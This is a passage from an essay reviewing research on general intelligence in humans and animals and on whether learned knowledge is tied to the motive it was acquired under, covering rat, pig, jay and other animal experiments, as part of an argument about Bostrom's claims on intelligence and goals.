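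Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory of the second kind, called mutualism, in 2006. In this theory, children start with unrelated abilities, and each ability helps the others to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches a child new words. If a child's vocabulary would reach a level of 10 on its own and their reasoning a level of 5, but each also gains a fifth of the level the other reaches, the two settle at about 11.5 and 7.3. Across many children whose starting levels are unrelated and equally variable, the final levels correlate at about 0.38, so a general factor appears even though the children have no general ability.

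Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. It holds that each test requires several processes, and that different tests share some of them. The most widely shared are executive processes, which control attention, hold information in mind and suppress distractions. Someone with poor control of attention will therefore do somewhat worse on almost every test, even if their other processes work well.

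General health might also produce a correlation between test scores. Harmful genes or a poor diet in childhood could make every mechanism in the brain work slightly worse, even if the mechanisms share no parts and don't help one another.

All of these explanations predict that two large and varied sets of tests will rank people in nearly the same way, so the fact that they do is not evidence for one explanation over another. In the mind with 100 processes, each set would use almost all of them. The influence of genes on *g* does not distinguish between the explanations either. Researchers have found genetic variants that affect many mental abilities at once, but under mutualism, a gene that improved one ability would also indirectly improve the others. According to *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, the biological mechanisms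 that the abilities share remain largely unknown.

Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, has an average correlation with *g* of about 0.72. This is very high for two psychological measures, and in some studies the two were indistinguishable. We would expect this if tests correlate because they share executive processes. It would also fit Spearman's theory if working memory were the general ability itself, but it is unlikely to be all of that ability, because holding information in mind is not enough to solve a logical problem.

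Mutualism predicts that correlations between test scores are weak in small children and grow stronger with age. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half and found three factors instead of one. That fits mutualism, but some of the tasks were so easy or so hard that the children's scores hardly differed, which would hide any general factor.

Researchers can also try to change one ability and see what happens to the rest. Some programmes that train working memory have raised intelligence test scores, but others have not, and the successful ones may have taught people better strategies. Training cannot change anyone's genes or childhood diet, so reliable gains would be evidence against general health as the only explanation of the general factor. Human studies have not yet shown such gains convincingly, though experiments with mice have come closer.

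It matters for the argument against Bostrom which explanation is right. Intelligence tests set people goals that no ancestor had, such as repeating digits backwards or copying a red and white pattern with blocks. If people use the same executive processes for all of them, then part of human intelligence already serves whatever goal the examiner sets, which is hard to reconcile with step 3. Mutualism and general health are easier to reconcile with it. Under either, every mechanism could remain tied to its own evolved purpose, and scores would still correlate because the mechanisms had helped one another develop or because the same health problems had affected them all. The close connection between *g* and working memory favours shared processes, though not decisively.

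### Mice, apes and birds

Psychologists can rear mice in identical cages and train them for weeks, which they cannot do with children. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that differ in what the animal senses and does. The mice learned to associate a signal with a shock, avoid a danger, find their way through a maze, pick out an odour and swim to a hidden platform. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and the first factor explained 38% of the variance. Other studies of mice have usually found between 30 and 40%.

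An animal's score depends on how nervous, active and hungry it is, as well as how clever it is. Matzel's group therefore gave 43 mice 21 further tests of traits such as fear, balance and running speed. These traits did not explain the general factor. Mice that explored more also learned faster, but a drug that reduces anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. In other experiments, the factor predicted how well mice searched a complicated maze, and whether they could work out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by ruling out the familiar ones. Training their working memory improved their general performance, mainly because they became better at ignoring distractions. These results come from small groups, but they are the best evidence that an animal's general factor reflects processes that many tasks share.

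The equivalent work on primates has hardly begun. Among marmosets and their relatives, females often solve more problems than males. Michèle Schubiger and colleagues found that this difference disappears after accounting for whether the animal was attending to the task. Females attend more because they are keener on food, while males spend more time looking out for danger. Without that adjustment, researchers would have mistaken a difference in motivation for a difference in intelligence.

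Studies of chimpanzees have produced conflicting results. Herrmann's team found two factors among 106 chimpanzees and no general one. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from much the same set and reported a general factor larger than one would expect from random data. Eighty-six of the animals performed similarly when tested again two years later. Burkart and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a statistical step called rotation, which spreads the shared variance over several factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them. This makes narrow abilities easier to see and a general factor harder. Hopkins's analysis shows a general factor before rotation but seems not to afterward.

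Hopkins also compared relatives and estimated that genes account for 53% of the variation in the general factor. News reports took this to mean that about half of the variation in chimpanzees' ability is genetic. *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* criticises this reading. The estimate applies only to the factor. If a factor explains a quarter of the variance in test scores, and genes explain half of the variance in the factor, then genes acting through the factor account for only an eighth of the variance in scores.

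Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on 11 tasks and found a general factor. They saw no sign of narrower abilities in addition to it, but with so few animals they could easily have missed such abilities.

The share of variance that researchers report can make animals look more like humans than they are. The table gives some of the figures Burkart and colleagues collected. The last column shows the correlation that would produce each figure in a principal component analysis if every pair of tasks correlated equally.

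| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | First factor's share | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Bowerbirds, first study | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
| Bowerbirds, second study | 11 | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |

Burkart and colleagues compare the 40% of variance that the general factor typically explains in mice with the 40% it typically explains in humans. But six unrelated tasks would already give 17%, and chance correlations among eleven birds could push this much higher. Human studies generally use more tests and far more participants, so 40% reflects stronger correlations in humans than in mice.

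Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided the problem by using the correlations themselves. They pooled 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of only about 0.19. With six tasks, that average gives a first component of about 32%. Researchers can therefore report that one factor explains a third of the variance even when success on one task predicts very little about success on another. The paper recommends that researchers examine the tasks separately and also consider how they are related. In its own example, this revealed genetic links between abilities that a single summary score would have hidden.

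The low average does not show that animals have no general abilities. Unreliable measurements weaken correlations, and a single attempt at a task is an unreliable measurement. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a 2019 experiment with pheasants, found mostly weak correlations even between nearly identical tasks, so strong correlations are unlikely between tasks as different as a colour puzzle and a maze.

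Later studies have used larger or better-designed sets of tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) chose pigeons because psychologists often give them much the same tasks as humans and other primates. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, they also report signs of a general structure. A 2024 study of dogs, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, found a common factor above several narrower abilities. The researchers treat this factor as a statistical construct that needs further checks before it is called *g*.

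Even a robust general factor might mean something different in each species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that animals' scores mostly reflect how fast they learn associations between actions and rewards, while humans look for rules. An animal that learned all associations quickly would do well on tests with colours, smells and mazes. It might still be a stored-value learner, whose past wants are built into what it knows.

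Higher scores do not reliably bring more offspring either. In one of the bowerbird studies, males that did better on the tasks had more success in mating, but in the other they did not. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, females with higher general performance were less successful at raising young to the point of leaving the nest. Burkart and colleagues think such results may reflect a trade-off, since resources an animal uses for its brain are unavailable for growth and breeding.

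### Comparing whole species

Researchers can also ask whether some species do better than others on tests in general. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory test, such as going round an obstacle or using a tool. A species-level factor, *G*, correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Great apes outperformed all other primates, and species with larger brains generally scored higher.

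Simon Reader and Kevin Laland used reports of natural behaviour instead. They counted how often researchers had seen 116 primate species invent new behaviours, learn from others and use tools. Species that did one of these more often also did the others more often. Reader, Laland and Yfke Hager later added reports of deception and of extracting hidden food, and found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variance across 62 species. Their ranking agreed with Deaner's, although his data came from the laboratory and theirs came mostly from the wild. Species with a high *G* also do better on independent tests of self-control.

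These percentages are much higher than those from studies of individuals, partly because a sample that runs from lemurs to chimpanzees is so varied. *G* and *g* also need not have the same cause. Across species, animals with long legs usually have long necks, because large animals have both. We can't infer from this whether long-legged giraffes have longer necks than other giraffes. Species might likewise differ in general ability while individuals within each species differ mainly in particular skills, or the other way round.

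The general factor often fails to appear when researchers give the same tasks to individuals from several species. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Federica Amici and colleagues analysed 99 animals from seven primate species and found that performance depended mostly on the species and the kind of task. They cite a study of macaques and baboons with a similar result. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues think that tests may hide the general factor when they are so easy for one species that nearly all its members get full marks. They compared children with chimpanzees and found that the children's lead was larger on tasks that reflected *g* more strongly. The relationship became almost perfect when they dropped the tasks on which children differed least from one another, but this left only three tasks, and three points fall close to a straight line quite often by chance.

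Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, make a more fundamental objection. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction from which nothing follows about how a mind works or how it evolved, and they give several ways in which species with quite separate mental mechanisms could still produce a *G*:

- Activities that researchers class as different may use the same specialised mechanism. Nobody has an agreed way of deciding where one domain ends and another begins.
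- Good depth vision and dexterous hands help with many tasks, and they also require a larger brain.
- Ways of life come as packages. Primates that eat leaves tend to live in small groups, travel short distances and seldom use tools. Each of these could involve a separate closed module, and the modules' performance would still correlate.
- Observers see more of everything in larger groups, so species that live in large groups will seem to innovate, deceive and learn from others more often.

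Burkart and colleagues answer that a method that produced only noise would not yield a factor that correlates with brain size and self-control. This is a good answer to the worry about observers, but a weaker one to the points about vision and ways of life, because if either explained the factor, we would still expect it to correlate with brain size. Deaner's laboratory results are less open to observer bias, but animals with better eyes and hands have an advantage in the laboratory too. *G* is therefore reasonable evidence that some primate species are better than others at many things, but poor evidence about whether a single mechanism is responsible.

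Shuker and colleagues are right that correlations do not reveal how a mind is built. But if they mean that *g* is uninformative, they are wrong, because experiments can investigate what underlies it, as the work on attention and working memory in mice does. Martins and Di Paolo (2017), in *Hierarchy, multidomain modules, and the evolution of intelligence*, argue that a strict choice between modules and *G* cannot account for the evidence. Burkart and colleagues reply that they never proposed such a choice.

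### Evolved modules, learned modules and culture

Burkart and colleagues describe the minds of humans and other vertebrates as a mixture that includes two kinds of module. They call a module primary if it evolved and develops in much the same way in every member of the species. Young cats, for example, pounce on small moving objects without being taught. A secondary module is a skill that an individual learned with effort and practised until it became automatic. For example, a strong chess player sees at a glance that a move is bad, and a good algebra student rearranges an equation without thinking about each step.

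Evolved and learned skills can both be fast and effortless, so speed and ease don't prove that a skill evolved. This weakens a common argument for massive modularity, which infers an evolved mechanism from people doing something quickly and automatically. Better evidence comes from how a skill varies. If neighbouring populations with similar genes have different skills, or if young animals reared by another species acquire the foster parents' habits, the animals must have learned them.

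Learned modules can also hide general intelligence. If two equally clever chimpanzees come from different communities, one that cracks nuts and one that fishes for termites, the first will do better with a stone and the second with a stick. Across many such animals, the correlation between the two skills may disappear. Most human studies avoid this problem because their participants had similar upbringings and education, and laboratory mice live in almost identical conditions. This may be one reason the general factor appears more clearly in humans and mice than in apes, although sample size also matters.

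General ability is an evolutionary puzzle. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, and a large brain slows an animal's development. An animal with a ready-made response to predators benefits at once, but a clever animal still has to discover something useful, and many experiments end in injury or poisoning. Even a brilliant discovery is lost when its inventor dies unless others have copied it. Some species have become very good at one thing without evolving general ability. Spotted hyenas rival large monkeys and apes in dealing with other members of their group, but there is no evidence that they are unusually clever at anything else.

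Burkart and colleagues think that social learning makes selection more likely to favour extra brain tissue, because animals that copy experienced adults more reliably gain valuable skills from it. This cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that social learning and general ability evolve together. Primate and bird species that innovate more do tend to learn more from one another and to have larger brains.

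Other explanations also fit this pattern. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, selection directly favours general intelligence in unpredictable conditions because it lets animals find new solutions when old ones fail. In support, birds with larger brains have more often established themselves where humans released them. Burkart and colleagues reply that almost any species would benefit from greater intelligence, so the benefit alone cannot explain why so few species evolved it. But octopuses use tools, play and recognise individual people, although most live alone, die young and never meet their parents. Social learning therefore cannot be the only way for intelligence to evolve.

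Andrew Whiten, who studies culture in chimpanzees, points out that copying might even reduce the need for intelligence. Chimpanzees in West Africa can learn to crack nuts by watching others, so most never need the ingenuity of the first nut-cracker. Children imitate adults' actions even when the actions visibly serve no purpose, which looks like the opposite of flexible reasoning. Storing many copied skills may need a large brain, but that is different from solving new problems well. The cultural hypothesis therefore explains how animals could sustain a large brain better than it explains why that brain would reason well.

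The secondary module is the part of this account that matters most for the question of goals. Natural selection did not give chess or algebra a standard of success, yet people who practise them acquire skills as fast and specialised as many evolved ones. If the account is right, a mind can build a new module around a goal it has learned, and Step 1 of the argument against Bostrom describes only some of the mind's modules.

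### A module for new problems?

Kanazawa, whose prediction about reasoning problems Kaufman and colleagues tested, has tried to fit *g* into a wholly modular mind. *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Kanazawa, 2004) starts from the idea that life on the African savannah hardly changed for more than a million years. People seldom needed to think, because evolved mechanisms already guided what they ate and whom they trusted. Occasionally, though, something unprecedented happened, such as lightning setting fire to the undergrowth near the camp, a drought destroying all the usual foods, or a flood cutting someone off from the band. Kanazawa proposes that general intelligence evolved as a module for such emergencies. In this account, it was one minor module among many, and it matters so much today only because we have surrounded ourselves with new things.

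Cosmides and Tooby, by contrast, think that the ability to improvise comes from many mechanisms working together. Kanazawa infers that, if they are right, people with high *g* should also be better at evolutionarily old tasks such as finding a mate or getting on with relatives, whereas on his own view *g* should help only with evolutionarily new ones.

Kanazawa tested this with a large American survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test. Scores correlated at 0.53 with years of schooling, 0.19 with income and −0.12 with number of children. They did not correlate with whether someone had ever married. People with higher scores also spent fewer evenings with siblings and other relatives.

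These figures are weak evidence. Schools teach vocabulary, which partly explains the link with schooling. The other measures record what people did rather than what they could do, and able people may want different things. Kanazawa acknowledges that very bright people may not want to marry or have children. Someone who sees little of their brothers and sisters may have moved to another city for work.

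Kanazawa also cites studies that found little relation between general intelligence and emotional intelligence, such as a Dutch study of 873 people that found a correlation of only 0.08. But that study used a self-report questionnaire, which measures how well people think they understand emotions rather than how well they do. Kanazawa's theory needs tests in which people solve old problems, and the closest thing to such tests, the reasoning experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, went against it.

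Another objection is that the theory contradicts itself. Koenigshofer (2017) argues in *General Intelligence* that natural selection can shape a mechanism only if the problem it solves recurs, and a novel problem by definition does not. Kanazawa answers that novel problems could have come up often enough, "a different problem each time". Koenigshofer replies that problems that come up often enough are recurrent. Lars Penke and colleagues similarly objected in 2011 that "everything our ancestors had not met" does not describe any particular problem.

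In 2005, Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald proposed instead that general intelligence is a domain-general adaptation to novelty and unpredictability. They drop the assumption that every adaptation must be a response to a specific recurring feature of the environment. For them, a mechanism counts as an adaptation if its results helped its owners to reproduce, and did so often enough over evolutionary time. Koenigshofer thinks that "often enough" still implies recurrence.

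This is correct as a point about wording, but it weakens Chiappe and MacDonald's argument less than Koenigshofer supposes. A kind of event can recur even if no single event does. The immune system produces an enormous variety of antibodies, so it can fight germs that no ancestor encountered. Unfamiliar germs kept arriving, and selection could act on that. In the same way, selection could act on the repeated arrival of unfamiliar problems, provided that one mechanism could help with many of them.

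Koenigshofer's own theory suggests how general intelligence could have evolved. New problems differ on the surface but share abstract relations that have always held. Similar things tend to behave similarly, some events go together, and causes have effects. Selection could therefore have built mechanisms that look for each of these relations, and general intelligence would consist of them working together. Koenigshofer calls the mechanisms specialised, and each does have a specific job. But a mechanism for working out causes applies to fires, rivers, tools and neighbours, so it is domain-general in what it works on. The remaining disagreement with Chiappe and MacDonald is therefore mostly about labels.

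All three theories have a consequence that their authors do not pursue. A mechanism for unfamiliar problems cannot have its own built-in standard of success, as Cosmides and Tooby think specialised mechanisms do, because people could not have evolved a separate standard for each problem before it arose. Its goals have to come from elsewhere in the mind. In Kanazawa's examples, the means are new but the goals come from familiar drives, such as wanting to escape a fire, find food or rejoin companions. These examples therefore give no direct evidence that the mechanism could serve a goal unconnected with any evolved drive. But a person who can work out how to cross a flooded river to get back to their band can use the same reasoning to cross it for a bet, or to leave the band.

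## Animal experiments: is knowledge tied to the motive it was learned under?

If step 3 of the argument against Bostrom is true of rats, a rat should be unable to use what it learned under one motive to serve another. Animals allow a cleaner test than people do, because an experimenter can change what a rat wants overnight, by withholding food or water or by depleting its salt, and then watch what it does before it can learn anything more. But the new motive is always another evolved drive, so if the rat can use its knowledge this way, that shows knowledge can serve several drives, not that it could serve any goal.

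### Sickness, shock and taste

What an animal can learn sometimes depends on the consequence involved. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water and set off a flash and a click with each lick. Some rats then received electric shocks, while others became ill. The experimenters later offered the rats sweet water without the flash and click, and unsweetened water with them. The shocked rats avoided the water with the flash and click but not the sweet water. The rats that had been ill did the opposite.

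The design is strong because it crosses two cues with two punishments. If rats noticed sweetness more than light and noise, both punishments should have put them off sweet water. If illness were the worse punishment, it should have put them off both the sweet water and the water paired with light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, so the team repeated the experiment with hungry rats and food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. Rats can also connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, although most other learning fails over such delays.

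Psychologists call this prepared learning, and it is good evidence for the kind of built-in assumption Cosmides and Tooby describe in their account of food aversions. But the bias affects which facts a rat learns, not what it can do with them. A rat that has learned to dislike a taste might only refuse to swallow it, or it might also stop doing anything it knows will produce that taste.

### Pigs, raccoons and instinctive drift

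The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland used food rewards to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. Over 14 years they worked with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where this training failed.

Keller and Marian Breland taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for one helping of food. The pigs learned fast and at first worked eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. A pig might eventually need ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in, as raccoons do when they wash a crayfish. Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule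 off a slide, but at least a fifth of them dragged it into the cage and pounded it on the floor.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the trained behaviour gave way to each species' natural way of getting food. Accidental rewards don't explain it. Some caged chickens had learned to pull a loop that made a toy bat hit a ball. When the Brelands removed the cage, the chickens chased the ball around the field, although they had never been able to reach it before.

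A planner would have kept depositing the coins because that was the quickest way to food. A stored-value learner would have done the same because depositing had led to food and rooting had only delayed it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compare the Brelands' cases with Pavlov's experiments, in which a signal that regularly comes before food starts to produce the animal's natural responses to food. On this reading, the coin had become a signal for food, so the pig rooted at it as it would at food. That would explain why the trouble appeared after long, successful training and why it grew worse when the Brelands made the animals hungrier.

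The Brelands' observations are vivid evidence that an evolved drive can take over behaviour even when that keeps the animal from getting what the drive is for. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because the Brelands never tested whether a rooting pig still knew what depositing a coin would bring. It may have known, just as people who bite their nails usually know the consequences. The Brelands also reported failures picked from a largely successful business, without comparison groups, so it is hard to tell how common instinctive drift is.

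### Birds that remember where they hid their food

The memory of birds that store food looks highly specialised. According to Stevens and colleagues (2016), a pinyon jay hides up to 25,000 pine nuts in autumn and retrieves them in winter. Wild jays and nutcrackers find 50 to 99% of their own stores. They rely on what they can see, without needing smell or searching favourite places at random. The urge to store is also strong. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* notes that scrub-jays keep hiding food even when recovery brings no reward, and that they hide stones when they have nothing edible.

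Yet the birds use this memory flexibly. Scrub-jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but wax worms rot. *Why might animals remember?* describes experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson in which jays dug up recently buried worms before peanuts, but chose peanuts first if the worms had been buried long enough to decay. In a later experiment, birds hid crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days they opened the first two trays and found, contrary to earlier experience, that crickets hidden three days before had rotted. On the sixth day they searched the third tray more for peanuts than for crickets. They had hidden those crickets before learning how fast crickets rot, so they must have combined their memory of where the food was with what they had since learned about it.

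How a bird uses this memory also depends on what it wants at the time. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, report that jays search less for hidden food that has lost its value to them. The memory also helps them protect food. According to *Time in mind*, scrub-jays that have stolen from others will later, once they are alone, move food that another bird watched them hide. So a mechanism can be specialised for one kind of information and still serve more than one motive, though eating and guarding food are closely related.

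### Learning a maze for nothing

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run through a maze for several days with no food at the end. Once he put food there, their errors fell sharply. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a fuller version in 1930, in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third first found it on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day.

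Tolman argued that the rats had been learning the layout but had had no reason to use it. He called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) points out that it counted against the period's beliefs that learning requires reward and that learning is the same thing as a change in behaviour.

The speed of the change matters most here, because a simple stored-value learner would improve more slowly. Ten days without food would leave every turn in the maze with the same value, and the first meal would raise only the value of the last turn before the food. Each further rewarded run would raise the value of the turn one step earlier. With ten junctions, the first correct turn would gain nothing until the tenth rewarded run, but the rats improved after one. A learner could speed this up by crediting every turn it made on the way to the food, but it would then also credit that day's wrong turns.

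The rats in the latent learning experiment, however, were hungry throughout, so their motive did not change. Their information changed on day 11, when they learned that the maze led to food. Even the unrewarded rats may have had some reward, since reaching the end got them out of the maze. The results show that an animal can learn something before it is of any use, but not whether it can use facts learned under one drive to satisfy another.

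In 1946, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt tested whether rats could use what they had learned while thirsty to find food when hungry. They let thirsty rats explore a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm and food at the end of the other. When they made the rats hungry instead, the rats kept choosing the water side. The rats may have failed because they don't plan, or only because they had paid little attention to the food while thirsty. Later versions of the experiment gave mixed results.

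### Rats that stop working for a food

Experimenters can avoid this problem by making sure that the animal has learned the relevant fact and then changing only how much it wants the outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Each rat then became ill after eating one of the two foods and learned to dislike it. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

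Each part of the design rules out a simpler explanation:

- Because the test produced no food, the rats could not discover during it that pressing now brought something nasty.
- Because the lever was absent when the rats became ill, they had no chance to associate pressing itself with illness.
- Because both groups had been ill, general weakness or lasting nausea cannot explain the difference between them.

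The remaining explanation is that a rat knew which food the lever produced and combined this with its new dislike of that food. A rat that had learned only how rewarding it was to press the lever would have kept pressing. Garcia's bias therefore limits which cues a rat associates with illness, but not how it uses the resulting dislike, since a dislike learned through illness can affect even an action as unnatural as pressing a lever.

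Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later found that rats often need one more step, which they called incentive learning. In experiments on thirst, rats learned two actions that earned different outcomes, one of which they had already sampled while very thirsty. When they were very thirsty again, they favoured the action that earned that outcome. A rat seems to need to taste something in a given state to learn how good it is in that state, before the state can guide its deliberate actions. Knowledge of what an action leads to transfers easily from one motive to another, but knowledge of how good the result will be depends more on experience of the motive.

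Practice can also remove the flexibility. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats stopped working for a food they had come to dislike if they had earned it with 100 lever presses, but not if they had earned it with 500. Rats also stay more responsive to changes in a food's value when more presses reliably bring more food than when food becomes available only after an unpredictable wait. Psychologists call the inflexible behaviour a habit. William James gave a human example in 1890, of absent-minded people who go upstairs to dress for dinner and get into bed instead.

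Long practice does not seem to bind knowledge to the motive that was present during the practice. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily shut down a small region at the front of the brain in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. They had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, but habit had overridden it. Overtraining may also produce habits less dependably than textbooks suggest. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce habits in people through long training and had failed each time.

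### A sudden appetite for salt

Devaluation makes an animal want something less. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge did the opposite, making rats want something they had only ever found disgusting.

Twelve rats had tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

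After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once the rats' salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the test day.

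Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model in which the pull of a cue depends on two quantities. Leaving out later rewards, it is

pull = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the effect of the animal's current bodily state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 50, log κ is about 3.9 and the lever's pull becomes about +1.9, without any new learning.

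The formula works only if salt shortage raises κ just for cues that predict salt. If κ rose for every cue, the third lever, whose learned value was near 0, would also have become attractive, but the rats continued to ignore it. Their brains must therefore have stored what the salt lever predicted, not just that it was bad. A learner that stored only the value would have no information that this bad thing was now worth having.

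In earlier studies, other rats in the same condition did not work for salt until they had tasted it again, as the theory of incentive learning predicts. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* treats the two findings as an apparent contradiction. Robinson and Berridge answer that the state of the body can directly make a cue attractive, whereas choosing an action usually relies on a memory of how good the result was. If so, the rats at the salt lever behaved much like the Brelands' pigs. The rats nibbled the metal lever because it signaled salt, even though it gave them none. Their response was as rigid as the pigs' rooting, but their knowledge of the signal was flexible enough to serve an appetite they had never felt before.

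The experiment used only 12 rats, so its strength depends on the size and suddenness of the change, both of which are impressive. The choice of salt appetite limits what it can show. Wild animals often run short of salt, and they have evolved hormones that make saltiness pleasant when they do. The rats had both a stored fact about saltiness and an evolved drive that could give it value. The result doesn't show whether a rat could use the same fact for a purpose that evolution had never connected with salt.

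### Tomorrow's breakfast

A salt-starved rat already feels its new appetite when it acts. Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that only humans can act for a need they do not yet feel. Food-storing birds are obvious candidates for exceptions.

Caroline Raby and colleagues tested western scrub-jays in 2007. On six mornings, each of eight birds was placed in one of two compartments, one that always provided breakfast and one that provided no food for the first two hours. All the food was powder, so the birds could not practise storing it. One evening, they received whole food items and could store them in either compartment. On average, they put about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the mornings, and the birds tended to store in each one the food it had lacked.

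Sérgio Correia and colleagues tested the birds' motives more directly in the same year. Before the jays stored anything, the researchers gave them their fill of one food, which reduces the desire for that food but not for others. They then fed the birds a different food before letting them recover their stores. The jays came to store a food they did not want at the time but would want later. Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported a similar result with Eurasian jays in 2012.

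Each of these results can be explained without foresight. Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays might tend to store a food wherever they have seen little of it, which would spread their supplies and account for the breakfast experiments. That tendency would not account for Correia's results, but the birds in that study stored food several times, so they could have learned at recovery which earlier choice had worked out well and then repeated it. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis also objected that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

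Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which planning for the future and spreading food evenly would lead birds to store food in different rooms. Over nine days, each bird visited three rooms in rotation and found food on alternate days. Some birds found food in the first room on two visits out of three, but could expect that room to be empty the next day. They found food in the second room only once, but could expect food there on their next visit. A bird that planned would store food in the first room, while one that only spread its supplies would choose the second.

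The six jays that completed this test did not consistently plan or spread their food. Three of them spread their stores almost evenly, and the analysis put the probability that the room made no difference at 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the spreading hypothesis and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version with two foods supported neither hypothesis. But each bird was tested only once, and in the earlier version one bird stored nothing and another stored one item. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that the design rules out very large effects. The design was also harder for the jays to follow than Raby's, since the food in each room kept changing.

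Tests on other species have not settled the matter. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes tests of whether animals can provide for a need they don't yet feel. In these tests, squirrel monkeys succeeded, but rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, asked how much of the evidence for foresight a bird without it could produce. Clayton had worked on the original jay experiments. They simulated 28 published experiments with a model bird that never imagines the future. If it finds a store empty or rotten, it becomes less inclined to hide that food in that place again, and if it finds the food intact, it becomes more inclined. It also becomes more inclined to store food in places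 where it has been hungry, which is enough to reproduce the breakfast result.

This model fitted the experiments at least as well as one that replays past events to predict what will happen. With the same small numbers of birds as the real experiments, it reproduced the key statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85 to 90% of them. Brea and colleagues suggest that the Canada jays may have failed because only six were tested, and the same reasoning implies that some of the successes were partly luck. Brea and colleagues had to adjust the model separately for each experiment, and both kinds of model fit the data. The existing experiments therefore can't be used to choose between the models, and the simulations do not show that jays cannot plan.

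Even the model without foresight keeps part of what the bird knows separate from what it wants. One component records which food is where and how old it is, and another tracks the bird's hunger for each food. Removing either made the model fit the data much worse. When the simulated bird looks for food, it combines the two, so it digs for peanuts it remembers burying if it wants peanuts, but not if it has just eaten them. When it hides food, it instead relies largely on stored preferences for particular places. On this account, a jay can use its memory to satisfy its current hunger but cannot work out what it will want tomorrow.

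## People in modern conditions: do goals come apart from what selection favoured?

In the animal experiments, when animals put old knowledge to new use, they always did so to satisfy another evolved drive. People are harder to experiment on, but they now live in conditions their ancestors never met, and many pursue aims that seem to have little to do with survival or reproduction. The clearest example is people who could raise many children but choose to have few.

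### Small families

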